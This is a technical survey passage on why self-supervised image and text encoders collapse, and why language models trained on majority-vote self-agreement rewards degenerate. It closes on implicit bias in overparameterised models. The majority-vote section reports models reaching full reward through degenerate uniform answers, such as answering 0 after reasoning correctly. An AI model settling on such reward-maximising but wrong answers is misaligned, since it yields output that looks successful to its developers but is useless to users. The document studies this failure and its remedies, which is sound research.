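Researchers still disagree about which mechanism matters in real networks. Some look for an implicit objective behind the updates. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) treats BYOL and SimSiam as alternating procedures that increase how much one view's encoding reveals about the other's. Such a procedure need not follow the gradient of a single function, so this interpretation is compatible with the theorem of Ponce and colleagues. But it relies on the predictor's dynamics to discourage collapse, which is what most needs explaining. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) describes the predictor as learning faster than the encoder and estimating how uncertain one encoding remains once the other is known.

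Wen and Li object that the middle of training matters more than its end. They started the predictor as the identity, which passes its input through unchanged, and trained only the entries that mix one number of the encoding with another. On three datasets of small images, the encoders were about as good as those trained with a standard predictor. The mixing entries grew early in training and then shrank, and in many cases the predictor finished close to the identity again. But when they kept the predictor at the identity throughout, the encoders were much worse. Two runs can therefore end with nearly the same predictor and very different encoders. The identity treats every direction alike, so the alignment that Tian and colleagues describe holds automatically for it, and alignment at the end of training cannot explain the difference.

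Their own explanation starts from data with a strong feature (one that is common or conspicuous) and a weak one. Without a predictor, all the network's outputs learn the strong feature, which is a dimensional collapse. With a predictor, one output learns the strong feature first, and the predictor can then use it to match the targets of the other outputs. Training therefore pushes those outputs less toward the strong feature. With stop-gradient and the scaling of the outputs, the predictor's use of the strong feature also produces larger updates toward the weak feature, so the other outputs learn the weak feature instead. The predictor then returns to the identity.

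Wen and Li proved that this happens in a two-layer nonlinear network trained on data with only those two features. In their experiments on images, they saw the mixing entries rise and then fall, but they describe this evidence as partial.

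## When does collapse return, and can the loss be changed to rule it out?

Most of the early evidence that SimSiam avoids collapse came from one network, ResNet-50. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained smaller networks of the same family on ImageNet, with Chen and He's settings and the same 500,000 updates. ResNet-50 scored 68.1%, ResNet-18 30.0%, and ResNet-34 16.8%, although ResNet-34 is larger than ResNet-18.

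The small networks were not simply too weak. BYOL, which has the same loss, reached 47.6% accuracy with ResNet-18, and SimSiam itself works well with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's small images. Li and colleagues suspected that the network was too small for the dataset, so they trained on 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ImageNet, with the same number of updates each time. They measured accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the class of the images with the most similar encodings. Accuracy peaked at 5% of the data for ResNet-18 and at 10% for ResNet-34, then fell and stayed low as the amount of data increased.

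With more data, the loss on the training pictures rose and the loss on unseen pictures fell, and neither changed direction at the point where accuracy peaked. From 10% of the data upwards, the two losses were almost equal, so the networks were not memorising their training pictures and failing on new ones.

Width mattered more than the number of parameters. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have a narrow design that produces encodings of 512 numbers, while ResNet-50 has a wide design that produces 2,048. A 26-layer network of the wide design scored 61.7% with 16 million parameters, while a 50-layer network of the narrow design scored 17.5% with 32 million. Li and colleagues suggest that each extra narrow layer is another point where information can be lost.

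### Predicting accuracy from the loss and the degree of collapse

The small networks had undergone dimensional collapse. When ResNet-18 trained on 5% of ImageNet or more, its encodings did not vary along about 80 of their 512 independent directions. Chen and He's check misses this kind of collapse because the numbers in an encoding still vary across pictures even when some are redundant.

Li and colleagues used a measure that does detect it. Order the independent directions by how far the encodings spread along them, from s₁ (the largest) to s_d. For each j, compute the share of the total spread that lies in the first j directions, then average these shares:

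AUC = (1/d) · Σⱼ (s₁ + … + sⱼ) / (s₁ + … + s_d)

If the spread is equal in four directions, the shares are 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 1, and their average is 0.625. If all the spread lies in one direction, every share is 1 and so is the average. With hundreds of directions, the lowest possible average is close to 0.5, and a higher average means more collapse.

They then fitted a linear formula to predict the accuracy of 22 trained SimSiam models. The loss alone explained 6% of the variance in accuracy, the collapse measure alone 21%, and the two together 95%.

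A low loss can mean that the encoder has learned to match the views of each picture, or that its encodings have lost so many directions that they have become easy to predict. Little collapse doesn't imply a good encoder either, because encodings can be well spread even when the encoder has hardly learned to match views. The ResNet-18 trained on 1% of the data had not collapsed at all, but it was less accurate than the one trained on 5%, which had collapsed slightly and had a much lower loss. Lower loss often came with more collapse, so each obscured the other's effect on accuracy. When the formula included both, the weight on the loss became seven times as large.

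The 95% comes from the same 22 models that the formula was fitted to, all narrow networks trained with SimSiam, so the formula would probably do worse on new models. But the fit is good evidence that the loss was missing one specific piece of information.

### Changing only the order of the pictures

Ordinary training goes through the whole dataset many times. Li and colleagues instead split ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained intensively on one chunk at a time, discarding each before moving on to the next. They also tried training on 40 chunks first and then on the whole dataset. The network, the loss and the number of updates stayed the same.

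| Order of the pictures | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset, repeatedly | 30.0% | 16.8% | 68.1% |
| One chunk at a time | 44.5% | 45.0% | 55.9% |
| 40 chunks, then the whole dataset | 48.3% | 50.3% | 67.6% |

ResNet-50 had not collapsed in the first place, so training in chunks only made it forget earlier pictures. In the mixed runs, the small network began to collapse as soon as it returned to the whole dataset but then recovered, apparently because the chunks had given it a better starting point. Li and colleagues do not know why chunks help. The loss over all of ImageNet has the same minima whatever order the pictures come in, so nobody could have predicted these differences from them.

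BYOL did not collapse with ResNet-18, and training in chunks made it slightly worse. Its moving average therefore prevents collapse in smaller networks, although ResNet-50 does not need it.

### Which directions grow at the start

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, give a condition for escaping collapse early in training. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which hide part of an input and predict its encoding from the encoding of the visible part. When the encoder is close to zero, each direction has a drive that makes it grow and a decay that makes it shrink. It grows if the drive divided by the decay is more than one. For the two-parameter network of the previous section, without weight decay, this ratio is

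τb / ρb² = (τ/ρ) · (1/b)

The ratio τ/(ρb) is more than one when b lies between zero and τ/ρ, which matches the earlier condition for growth. The factor τ/ρ depends on how well one view predicts the other, and the factor 1/b depends on the predictor. In a larger linear network, one can count the directions with a ratio above one before training starts. The encodings can gain at most that many directions as they leave the collapsed state. De Melo Costa and colleagues found the predicted boundary between learning and collapse in more than 800 configurations of a simple JEPA for tabular data.

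In this linear theory, the speed of the moving average affects how fast a direction grows but not whether it grows, so the theory does not explain why BYOL protected ResNet-18 when SimSiam did not. The theory covers only the first stage of training, when the predictor has barely changed, but the small SimSiam networks lost directions gradually.

### Encodings that deteriorate late in training

A network that escapes collapse early in training can also deteriorate later. When Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with SimSiam on Places365, a dataset of scenes, accuracy peaked about a fifth of the way through and then fell as the encodings collapsed. In Ponce and colleagues' long video experiment, accuracy also fell late in the stop-gradient run but not in the moving-average run. But a late fall in accuracy does not prove collapse, and the largest such fall is of a different kind.

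In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion curated pictures. As in BYOL, the network learns to match a slowly changing copy of itself. It produces one encoding for the whole picture and one for each small square, or patch. Over a million updates, the whole-picture encoding kept getting better at classifying ImageNet. But after about 200,000 updates the patch encodings got worse at segmentation, the task of labelling what each part of a picture shows, and they eventually fell below their early level. The encodings of unrelated patches had become similar. Siméoni and colleagues call this a collapse of the patch features, but it is far from the degenerate solution, since the whole-picture encoding was still improving at classification.

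They repaired it with an extra loss term, Gram anchoring. Let X hold the current network's patch encodings for one picture, one per row and each scaled to length one, and let G hold those of an earlier version of the network. The term is

‖XXᵀ − GGᵀ‖²

The entries of XXᵀ are the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches, so the patch encodings can change freely as long as their similarities to one another stay close to those in an earlier version of the model. Siméoni and colleagues added the term only after a million updates, and segmentation improved markedly within the next 10,000. Using the model from 100,000 or 200,000 updates as the earlier version worked about equally well, but using the one from a million updates gave worse results.

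The developers found a stage of training at which the patch encodings were good and changed the loss to preserve them, so they did not have to define a good encoding. This works only if someone has noticed the decline and kept a copy of the network from before it. The choice of copy also matters. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of this kind of training, found that the effects of anchoring depend on the reference network and on the size of the model.

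### The same recipe on text

In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained one JEPA on 100,000 pictures and another on 100,000 English sentences. Both used a predictor, a stop-gradient and a moving-average target. The text encoder collapsed, while the picture encoder stayed stable.

Their explanation starts from the squared distance, which a predictor minimises by guessing the average of all possible targets. The hidden part of a picture usually resembles its surroundings, so the average is a sensible guess. But a sentence such as "she ordered a cup of …" has several good endings. Suppose two equally likely endings have the encodings 1 and −1. The best guess is 0, and the average squared error is 1. The encoder can lower this error by moving the two encodings closer together. At 0.1 and −0.1, the error is only 0.01, although the context is no more informative than before.

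At about update 9,340, the loss on unseen sentences jumped. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the encodings spread, rose briefly from about 4.66 and then fell to 1.57. The context had been a poor predictor of the hidden words long before this collapse, so the collapse can't have been the cause. The same pattern appeared with five different samples of sentences.

In a larger test with 3 million sentences, a classifier on the JEPA's encodings scored 50.0% at telling positive film reviews from negative ones and 33.3% on a task with three possible answers, both equal to chance. BERT, a standard text encoder that predicts a probability for each possible word, scored 81.9% and 59.7%. BYOL also fell to chance on the film reviews when both copies of a sentence had words missing, but it scored 61.8% when one copy was intact and the other had some words replaced. This supports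 the idea that ambiguous gaps cause the collapse.

Another possible cause is weak prediction combined with weight decay. Stop-gradient removes the direct pull towards merging targets, and in the two-parameter network unpredictable variation in the target had no effect on the updates. But that network does collapse if the views predict each other too weakly to offset weight decay, and Dinh and Vo increased weight decay tenfold during training.

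The comparison with pictures is also less clear than it looks. The picture encoder's effective rank was only 4.7 to 4.85, barely higher than the text encoder's before its collapse. Dinh and Vo chose the learning-rate schedule to make the collapse slow enough to observe, and tuned neither system for its own data. So this recipe is unsafe for text, but other ways of predicting encodings may work.

### Putting the spread of encodings into the loss

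Developers can also change the loss so that a collapsed encoder scores badly. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, keep the term that makes views predict one another and add a term called SIGReg. It compares the encodings with an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that follows the same bell curve in every direction. A training step computes it like this:

1. Encode a batch of pictures.
2. Draw a number of random directions in the space of encodings.
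3. Project every encoding onto each direction, so that each picture becomes a single number z.
4. For each direction, measure how far these numbers are from a standard bell curve.
5. Average the mismatches, and add the result to the prediction loss with an adjustable weight.

The test in step 4 uses the characteristic function, the average of e^{itz} over the batch for various values of t. For a standard bell curve it equals e^{−t²/2}, which is about 0.61 at t = 1. If the encoder returns zero for every picture, it equals 1 at every t, so the mismatch is large in all directions. Dimensional collapse also fails the test, because encodings that lie in a flat sheet have zero variance in some directions, while a standard bell curve has variance 1. The variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the encodings, and it equals 1 in every direction only if Σ is the identity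 matrix.

Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian for developers who do not know how the encodings will be used. If the encodings spread unevenly, a regularised linear classifier has a larger systematic error on at least one task than it would with an even spread. They prove that the isotropic Gaussian minimises a measure of this error for nearest-neighbour methods, among all distributions with the same total variance.

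LeJEPA needs no stop-gradient or moving average, because ordinary gradient descent on its loss no longer leads towards a constant encoder. It scored 79% on ImageNet with a large vision transformer, and training remained stable at 1.8 billion parameters. In a smaller network, the training loss correlated strongly with accuracy, whereas in the SimSiam models the loss alone explained almost none of the variation in accuracy.

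A loss that rules out collapse can still have useless solutions. A large enough network could give each training picture its own code, drawn at random from a Gaussian, and return that code for every view of the picture. The views would match perfectly and the codes would have the right distribution, so the loss would be about as low as it can be. But the codes of two cats would be no more alike than those of a cat and a mountain. Real networks trained with SIGReg evidently do not learn this solution, so something other than the loss must be preventing it. Dinh and Vo make the related point that, for text, SIGReg controls how the encodings spread overall but not whether the context can predict them, so it is not guaranteed to solve their problem.

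### A theorem that depends on varied targets

Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, claims a guarantee for a JEPA that predicts a probability distribution over encodings instead of a single point. Its loss has two parts. One is the average of −log p(Z), where Z is the encoding of the hidden part and p is the distribution that the predictor assigns to it. The other penalises target distributions that differ from a fixed prior, such as a standard Gaussian. The theorem states that no global optimum has a constant context encoder, under two assumptions:

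- The target encoder gives different distributions for at least two inputs.
- The predictor is able to give different predictions for different context encodings.

Suppose the context encoder is constant. The predictor then has to use the same distribution for every picture, and the lowest prediction loss it can reach is the entropy of the targets,

H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(Z; X)

where X is the hidden part of the picture. H(Z | X) is the randomness left in the encoding when X is known, and I(Z; X) measures how much the encoding reveals about X. If the targets vary with X, then I(Z; X) is positive, and a predictor with an informative context could avoid some of that loss.

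The argument also depends on the visible part of the picture carrying information about the hidden part. If the two were independent, a constant encoder would do as well as any other, even if both of Huang's assumptions held.

The assumption that the targets vary is a bigger problem, because in VJEPA the target encoder is a moving average of the context encoder. If the context encoder became constant and stayed that way, the targets would become constant too and the theorem would no longer apply. Why the targets continue to vary is therefore still an open question, as it is in BYOL.

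The penalty does not rule out collapse, because it applies to each input separately. It is zero when every input has exactly the prior as its target distribution, which is itself a form of collapse. SIGReg avoids this by testing the whole batch at once. In Huang's published algorithm, the penalty also depends only on the target encoder, which gradient descent does not train, so it does not affect the updates. Huang concludes that the structure of the objective prevents collapse, but the theorem supports this only while something else keeps the targets varied.

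### What leading systems use in 2026

Moving-average targets remain common in self-supervised vision. *PoseBench* (2026) describes DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 as the same recipe at increasing scale, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) uses DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline for ultrasound images. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tumours, uses the recipe and Gram anchoring, and its reference is its own network at 200,000 updates.

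The best-known systems use both the loss and the training procedure to prevent collapse, so the distinction between the two is sharper in theory than in practice. DINOv3, for example, combines a moving average with a loss term that spreads out the encodings within each batch, and its training also balances how the targets are distributed.

Recent results conflict on how much the moving average still contributes. In *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), removing it lowered accuracy and effective rank in two kinds of JEPA, and removing stop-gradient as well brought accuracy close to chance. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that training without the moving average needs slightly different settings.

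SIGReg often makes training more reliable without making the final encoder better. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trained JEPAs on satellite orbits. Their best-scoring model used a moving-average target, but such runs often collapsed. A version with SIGReg trained stably. In *Polis* (2026), trained on 3D city scans, an encoder with SIGReg worked, while a hybrid with a moving-average teacher collapsed. The hybrid lacked some of the usual safeguards, so its collapse is not evidence against such teachers in general.

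Headline scores don't show which approach is better. A shortened DINOv3 run scored 87.2% on ImageNet, against 79% for LeJEPA, but DINOv3 trained on far more images. In a test on galaxy photographs with one labelled example per class, a ResNet-34 trained on galaxies with LeJEPA scored 31.1%, against 30.2% for a small DINOv3 model trained on everyday images.

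## What happens when language models are trained to agree with themselves?

Image encoders can stay useful under non-contrastive training because their updates do not move them toward the degenerate solution. Some methods for training language models reward a model for agreeing with itself, and a model that always does so gets a perfect score even if its answers are wrong. Training with these methods usually improves the model at first, but the updates eventually push it toward this degenerate solution.

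Developers normally train a model to reason by giving it questions with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each question, and the solutions that end in the right answer earn a reward. Known answers are expensive, and fewer people can supply them as models approach expert level. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested a reward that needs none, based on a majority vote. A training step goes like this:

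1. Pick 16 questions.
2. Have the model write 32 solutions to each.
3. Read off the final answer of every solution and find the most common answer to each question.
4. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
5. Update the parameters so that rewarded solutions become more likely, then repeat with new questions and the updated model.

The average reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the answers to each question agree. The shared answer can be right, wrong, or the same for every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of the last case, from a small model after 846 steps of training on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right formula for the speed of a wheel and again answered 0, and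 both answers earned the full reward.

### Why the starting majority usually wins

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, the model picks the right one with probability p, and three samples vote. The majority is right if all three samples are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 60%, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If p is 40%, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, or 35.2%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for any number of samples. As the number of samples grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% if p is above 50% and, by the same reasoning, zero if p is below 50%.

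Training feeds this difference back into the model. At p = 60%, a right answer earns the reward unless both of the other samples are wrong, so its chance of a reward is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. A wrong answer's chance is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The right answer therefore becomes more likely. At p = 40% the two chances swap, and the wrong answer becomes more likely. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculated the average update for this case. It changes the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the step size times

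F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With a step size of 1, an average update raises p from 60% to 61.1%, or lowers it from 40% to 38.9%. After about 35 such updates, the model answers the first question correctly 95% of the time and the second correctly 5% of the time.

The average reward for three samples is 1 − p(1 − p), because every sample earns the reward if all three agree and two of the three earn it otherwise.

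| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that the majority is right | Average reward | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.91 | −0.072 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.76 | −0.048 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.76 | 0.048 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 0.91 | 0.072 |

F is exactly the slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds, so the average update is ordinary gradient ascent on the reward. In the image case, stop-gradient updates were not the slope of any function, and the useful encoder was at a point where the loss still had a slope. Here, training moves away from the reward's minimum at 50% and towards one of two equally high maxima, depending on which side of 50% the model starts.

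The votes change with the model, although each update treats them as fixed. A moving target like this helps prevent collapse in BYOL, but not here, because the votes' dependence on the model doesn't oppose the update. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a reward equal to the chance that another sample gives the same answer. If S is the chance that two samples agree, an update that holds this reward fixed changes the logit of an answer with probability p in proportion to p(p − S). The full gradient is exactly twice that, so holding the reward fixed halves the gradient without changing its direction. Stop-gradient had the same effect in SimSiam without a predictor.

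*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) has a theorem that majority-vote training on a single question, with any number of possible answers, ends with the model always giving its initial majority answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result. The 2026 theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. The paper also concludes that the probability of the other answers shrinks geometrically, but this does not follow, because a probability can rise at every update and still level off below 1. In Ding's equation, the minority's share eventually shrinks only about as fast as one over the number of updates.

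The theorem's direction is consistent with an experiment in which a model was trained on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of votes. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

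### Early gains and later collapse

A model that is right more often than not can improve a lot when training strengthens its preferences. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. At its best, it solved about twice as many as before training. When trained on two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the true answers.

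On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward suddenly jumped. After this collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. Training on the easier MATH set for more than two passes led to a similar fall.

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent this. Using a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they varied the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every run eventually got worse. When they combined the settings that had made training most stable, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three models trained with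 majority votes on MATH, including one with 8 billion parameters.

The details of the reward affect how the model degenerates. He and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence:

- One multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a solution. Each extra word lowers the product, so the model's solutions became too short.
- Two average the model's uncertainty over the words. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model padded its solutions with repetition.
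- The fourth, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities for each next word are from being equal. It got worse slowly, as majority voting did.

How long training helps depends on the starting model. When majority votes determined the rewards, almost none of the rewards matched the true answers after 40 steps for one Llama model and after 200 for one Qwen model. For another Qwen model, which had already learned from written reasoning, more than 80% matched throughout. Across seven models, those that took longest to collapse also gained most from training with true answers. The time to collapse therefore gives some indication of how much useful knowledge a model starts with. Because the useful model appears only partway through training, developers also have to stop in time. To do this, Shafayat and colleagues needed true answers to just 1% of the problems.

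### Why training on more questions can cause collapse

He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 problems to 16,384, with 600 updates each. Accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and fell with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model's answers agreed with each other almost completely, and it still answered well. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on a test of only 30 questions.

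The theory of a single question does not explain this. It predicts that each question settles on its own favourite answer, and gives no reason for all questions to end up with the same one. Ding's explanation is that questions share parameters. In Ding's model, there are N questions with two possible answers, + and −, and half of the questions start out leaning each way. The log-odds of + for question i are

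zᵢ = uᵢ + kv

Here uᵢ affects only question i, v affects all questions, and k sets how strongly. In a language model, v could be a general preference for some number or format. The average motion during training is

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηk² · (average of F over all questions)

where η is the step size. The part divided by N moves each question towards its own favourite, and it slows down as N grows because each question comes up less often. The part with k² moves all questions towards the same answer and does not slow down.

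At the start, the leanings cancel and the average of F is zero, but random sampling soon moves it slightly away from zero. A small common push grows while the favourite answers have probabilities below about 79%, and fades above that. With more questions, each favourite answer takes longer to pass 79%, so the common push has longer to grow.

Ding simulated this with k = 0.1 and every favourite starting at 62%. The favourite was right for 80% of the questions. Below about 536 questions, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above that number, every question ended with the same answer, accuracy fell to 50% and the reward reached 0.999. This threshold is close to He and colleagues', but that means little because Ding chose k, and doubling k cuts the threshold to less than a quarter of its value.

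A test on a small network is better evidence for the mechanism. The network read six digits and judged whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding built one version so that swapping the two halves always reversed its answer, which removed any push towards one answer for all inputs. That version never collapsed, but it collapsed when Ding added a shared parameter back.

The theory is less reliable for predicting which networks will collapse. For one network, it predicted that the common push would not grow, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding also did not test a pretrained language model. Two other results do fit the theory. He et al. found that base models, which start with more varied answers, collapsed sooner than versions with further training. When Shafayat et al. used only the easiest third of DAPO, on which the model's answers were more consistent, collapse came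 much later.

Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across all questions. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. Ruling out one degenerate solution left others available, as with LeJEPA's loss, which random codes can satisfy.

### Chance decides close races

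Even for a single question, the initial favourite does not always win. With only a few samples per vote, the second most likely answer sometimes gets the majority, and a short run of such votes can put it ahead for good. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often this happens. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own parameter and training steps are small, the runner-up wins with probability

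P(Y > g / (s√η))

where Y is a standard normal random number, g is the initial gap between the two answers in log-odds, η is the step size and s measures the noise in the votes. In one of their simulated questions, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the formula, a step a quarter of the size would lower that to about 15%. The reward is the same in both cases, so nobody could work out the difference from the reward alone.

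In a real network, an update that makes one answer less likely also changes the probabilities of the others, by amounts that depend on the parameters they share. This can give the second most likely answer an advantage. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects in three language models before training them on multiple-choice questions with ten options. They then simulated the training, and the simulations predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The answer that was most likely at the start won 68% of the time when 64 questions shared a training run, and 83% when each question had its own.

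In the sets of questions that Hwang and colleagues kept training on, none of the 1,792 answers that reached 95% ever lost its lead. The assumption by He and colleagues that the majority never changes is therefore good late in training, but it can fail early when two answers are close. Hwang and colleagues' calculation assumes single-letter answers, no penalty for moving away from the original model and no reward for trying other answers. It may not carry over to long written solutions.

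### How wrong votes can produce useful updates

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training a model to agree with itself can change its majority answer to a question from wrong to right, because the questions in a batch affect one another. If training only strengthened the most common answer to each question, this could happen only by luck.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice, once with rewards based on votes and once with rewards based on true answers, using 256 questions per update and 16 solutions to each. They also recorded the gradient of every solution, so they could calculate the update each reward would have produced from the same solutions. After they corrected for noise from the limited number of questions, the two updates pointed in the same direction to within measurement error. Before any training, this was true of all five models they examined.

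A question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The rest came from other questions in the batch, so a wrong vote matters only if many wrong votes push the model in the same direction. A hundred updates of equal size add up to 100 times a single update if they point the same way, but only about 10 times if their directions are unrelated. Updates from right votes share a direction and add up, while most errors from wrong votes cancel.

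Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards. Flipping 20% of them at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. When they instead chose which 20% to flip by a rule based on the length of the solution, the cosine between the corrupted and the true update fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

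In the run with votes, 66 hard problems that the model did not train on had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps, 13 of them had a right one, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce. This contradicts any account in which training on a question changes only the answers to that question. Training with true answers still produced a better model than training with votes. On the test set MATH-500, the majority of 64 samples was right for 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training with votes and 84.5% after training with true answers.

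In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems chosen so that almost all majorities were wrong still improved on two other tests. This result is harder to explain, because there were too few correct majorities to outweigh the wrong ones. The model may have learned something general, such as how to lay out a solution. Qwen models can also improve even with random rewards.

Wilson and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with Ding's, which depends on a direction that all questions share. The two can be reconciled if that direction is weak at first and grows. The errors that Wilson and colleagues measured at different steps were slightly related, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they added up a little faster than unrelated errors would. But the run lasted only about 20 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed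 after hundreds. The run's outputs also became sharply more random after step 15, a change the paper does not analyse. Cancellation is therefore a plausible reason for the early gains, and the shared direction for the later collapse, but neither paper follows a language model through both stages.

### Bonuses for rare answers, and outside checks

A model's answers to each question become less varied long before it gives the same answer to every question. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH-500 questions with majority votes. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 67.4% to 79.3%. But the share of questions it got right at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.6% to 83.2%, so it had stopped finding some solutions it used to find.

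Hwang and Hwang calculated how large a bonus for rare answers has to be to prevent this. In a group of G samples, their bonus gives each sample

c · ln(G / number of samples with the same answer)

Suppose seven of eight samples agree. Each of the seven gets 1 from the vote plus c · ln(8/7), and the eighth gets only c · ln 8. The rare answer scores higher if c · ln 7 is more than 1, which requires c to be above 0.514.

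The threshold also depends on when the bonus is added. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. The standard deviation of seven ones and a zero is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the majority's advantage. If the bonus is added after this division, the threshold for c is about 1.55, or about 1.4 if the model's answers still vary.

They checked these values with a small mathematics model on 128 problems, half of them chosen because the initial majority answer was wrong. Without a bonus, the model settled almost entirely on one answer for 66% to 79% of the problems that were open at the start. With c = 0.6, it did so for at most 2% of them when the bonus came before the division and for 62% to 77% when it came after.

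The bonus kept right answers available but didn't make the model prefer them. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was right for 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it, but single attempts were right only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1%. Hwang and Hwang also proved, for a single question, that a bonus treating all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep the right answer from disappearing but can't move it ahead of a more popular wrong one. The proof doesn't account for the influence of other questions, which Wilson and colleagues found to be large.

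Zhou and colleagues avoided the drop in single-attempt accuracy by rewarding novelty only among solutions on the same side of the vote. Any solution in the majority still scores higher than any outside it. This and two other changes that keep answers varied gave 79.8% for single attempts and 93.8% for 16.

Keeping the labels fixed is a more direct remedy. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the original model and never updated them, training was more stable and accuracy was about as good. The fixed labels differ between questions, so giving one answer to everything no longer scores perfectly. Wilson and colleagues had less encouraging results with old labels, which were nearly as accurate as new votes but produced updates containing much less of what the model would have learned from true answers. However, they measured individual updates, while Shafayat and colleagues measured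 final accuracy.

With other remedies, total agreement is still a best solution. *Co-rewarding* takes votes from the model's answers to both a question and a reworded version of it. Its training stayed stable, but a model that always answers 0 would still get full reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from outside the model. A second language model turns each solution into a short program, a computer runs it, and solutions whose answers match the output get extra votes. For one small model, accuracy on a competition test was 7.7% before training, 15.8% after training with ordinary votes and 20.8% after training with the check. Solutions that fail the check still get one vote each, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer still gets full reward. The check can correct a wrong majority only while some samples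 still contain the right answer.

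## When many solutions score equally well, what decides which one training finds?

A language model trained to agree with itself can earn full reward by settling on any answer, and its starting preferences mostly decide which. Ordinary training has similar ties. A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit all the examples in infinitely many ways, which give different outputs for new inputs. These solutions all have the same loss, so the implicit bias of the training determines which one it finds. In small enough models, one can calculate this bias.

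### One equation with many solutions

Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and give it a single training example with the input (1, 2) and the correct output 5. The loss is

L = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The gradient is the error multiplied by (1, 2), so every update moves the parameters along that one direction. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), and training from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8). Each is the point on the line nearest to the start.

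We can instead write w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² and train u₁ and u₂. The slope with respect to each u contains that u as a factor, so each u grows in proportion to its own size, and u₂ grows at twice the relative rate of u₁. If w₁ and w₂ both start at 0.0001 and the steps are small, w₂ grows about 25,000-fold while w₁ grows only about 158-fold, the square root of 25,000.

| What training adjusts | Starting (w₁, w₂) | Solution found | Prediction for the new input (1, 1) |
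|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 3.0 |
| w₁ and w₂ | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 4.2 |
| u₁ and u₂ | (0.0001, 0.0001) | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.5 |
| u₁ and u₂ | (1, 1) | (1.35, 1.82) | 3.2 |

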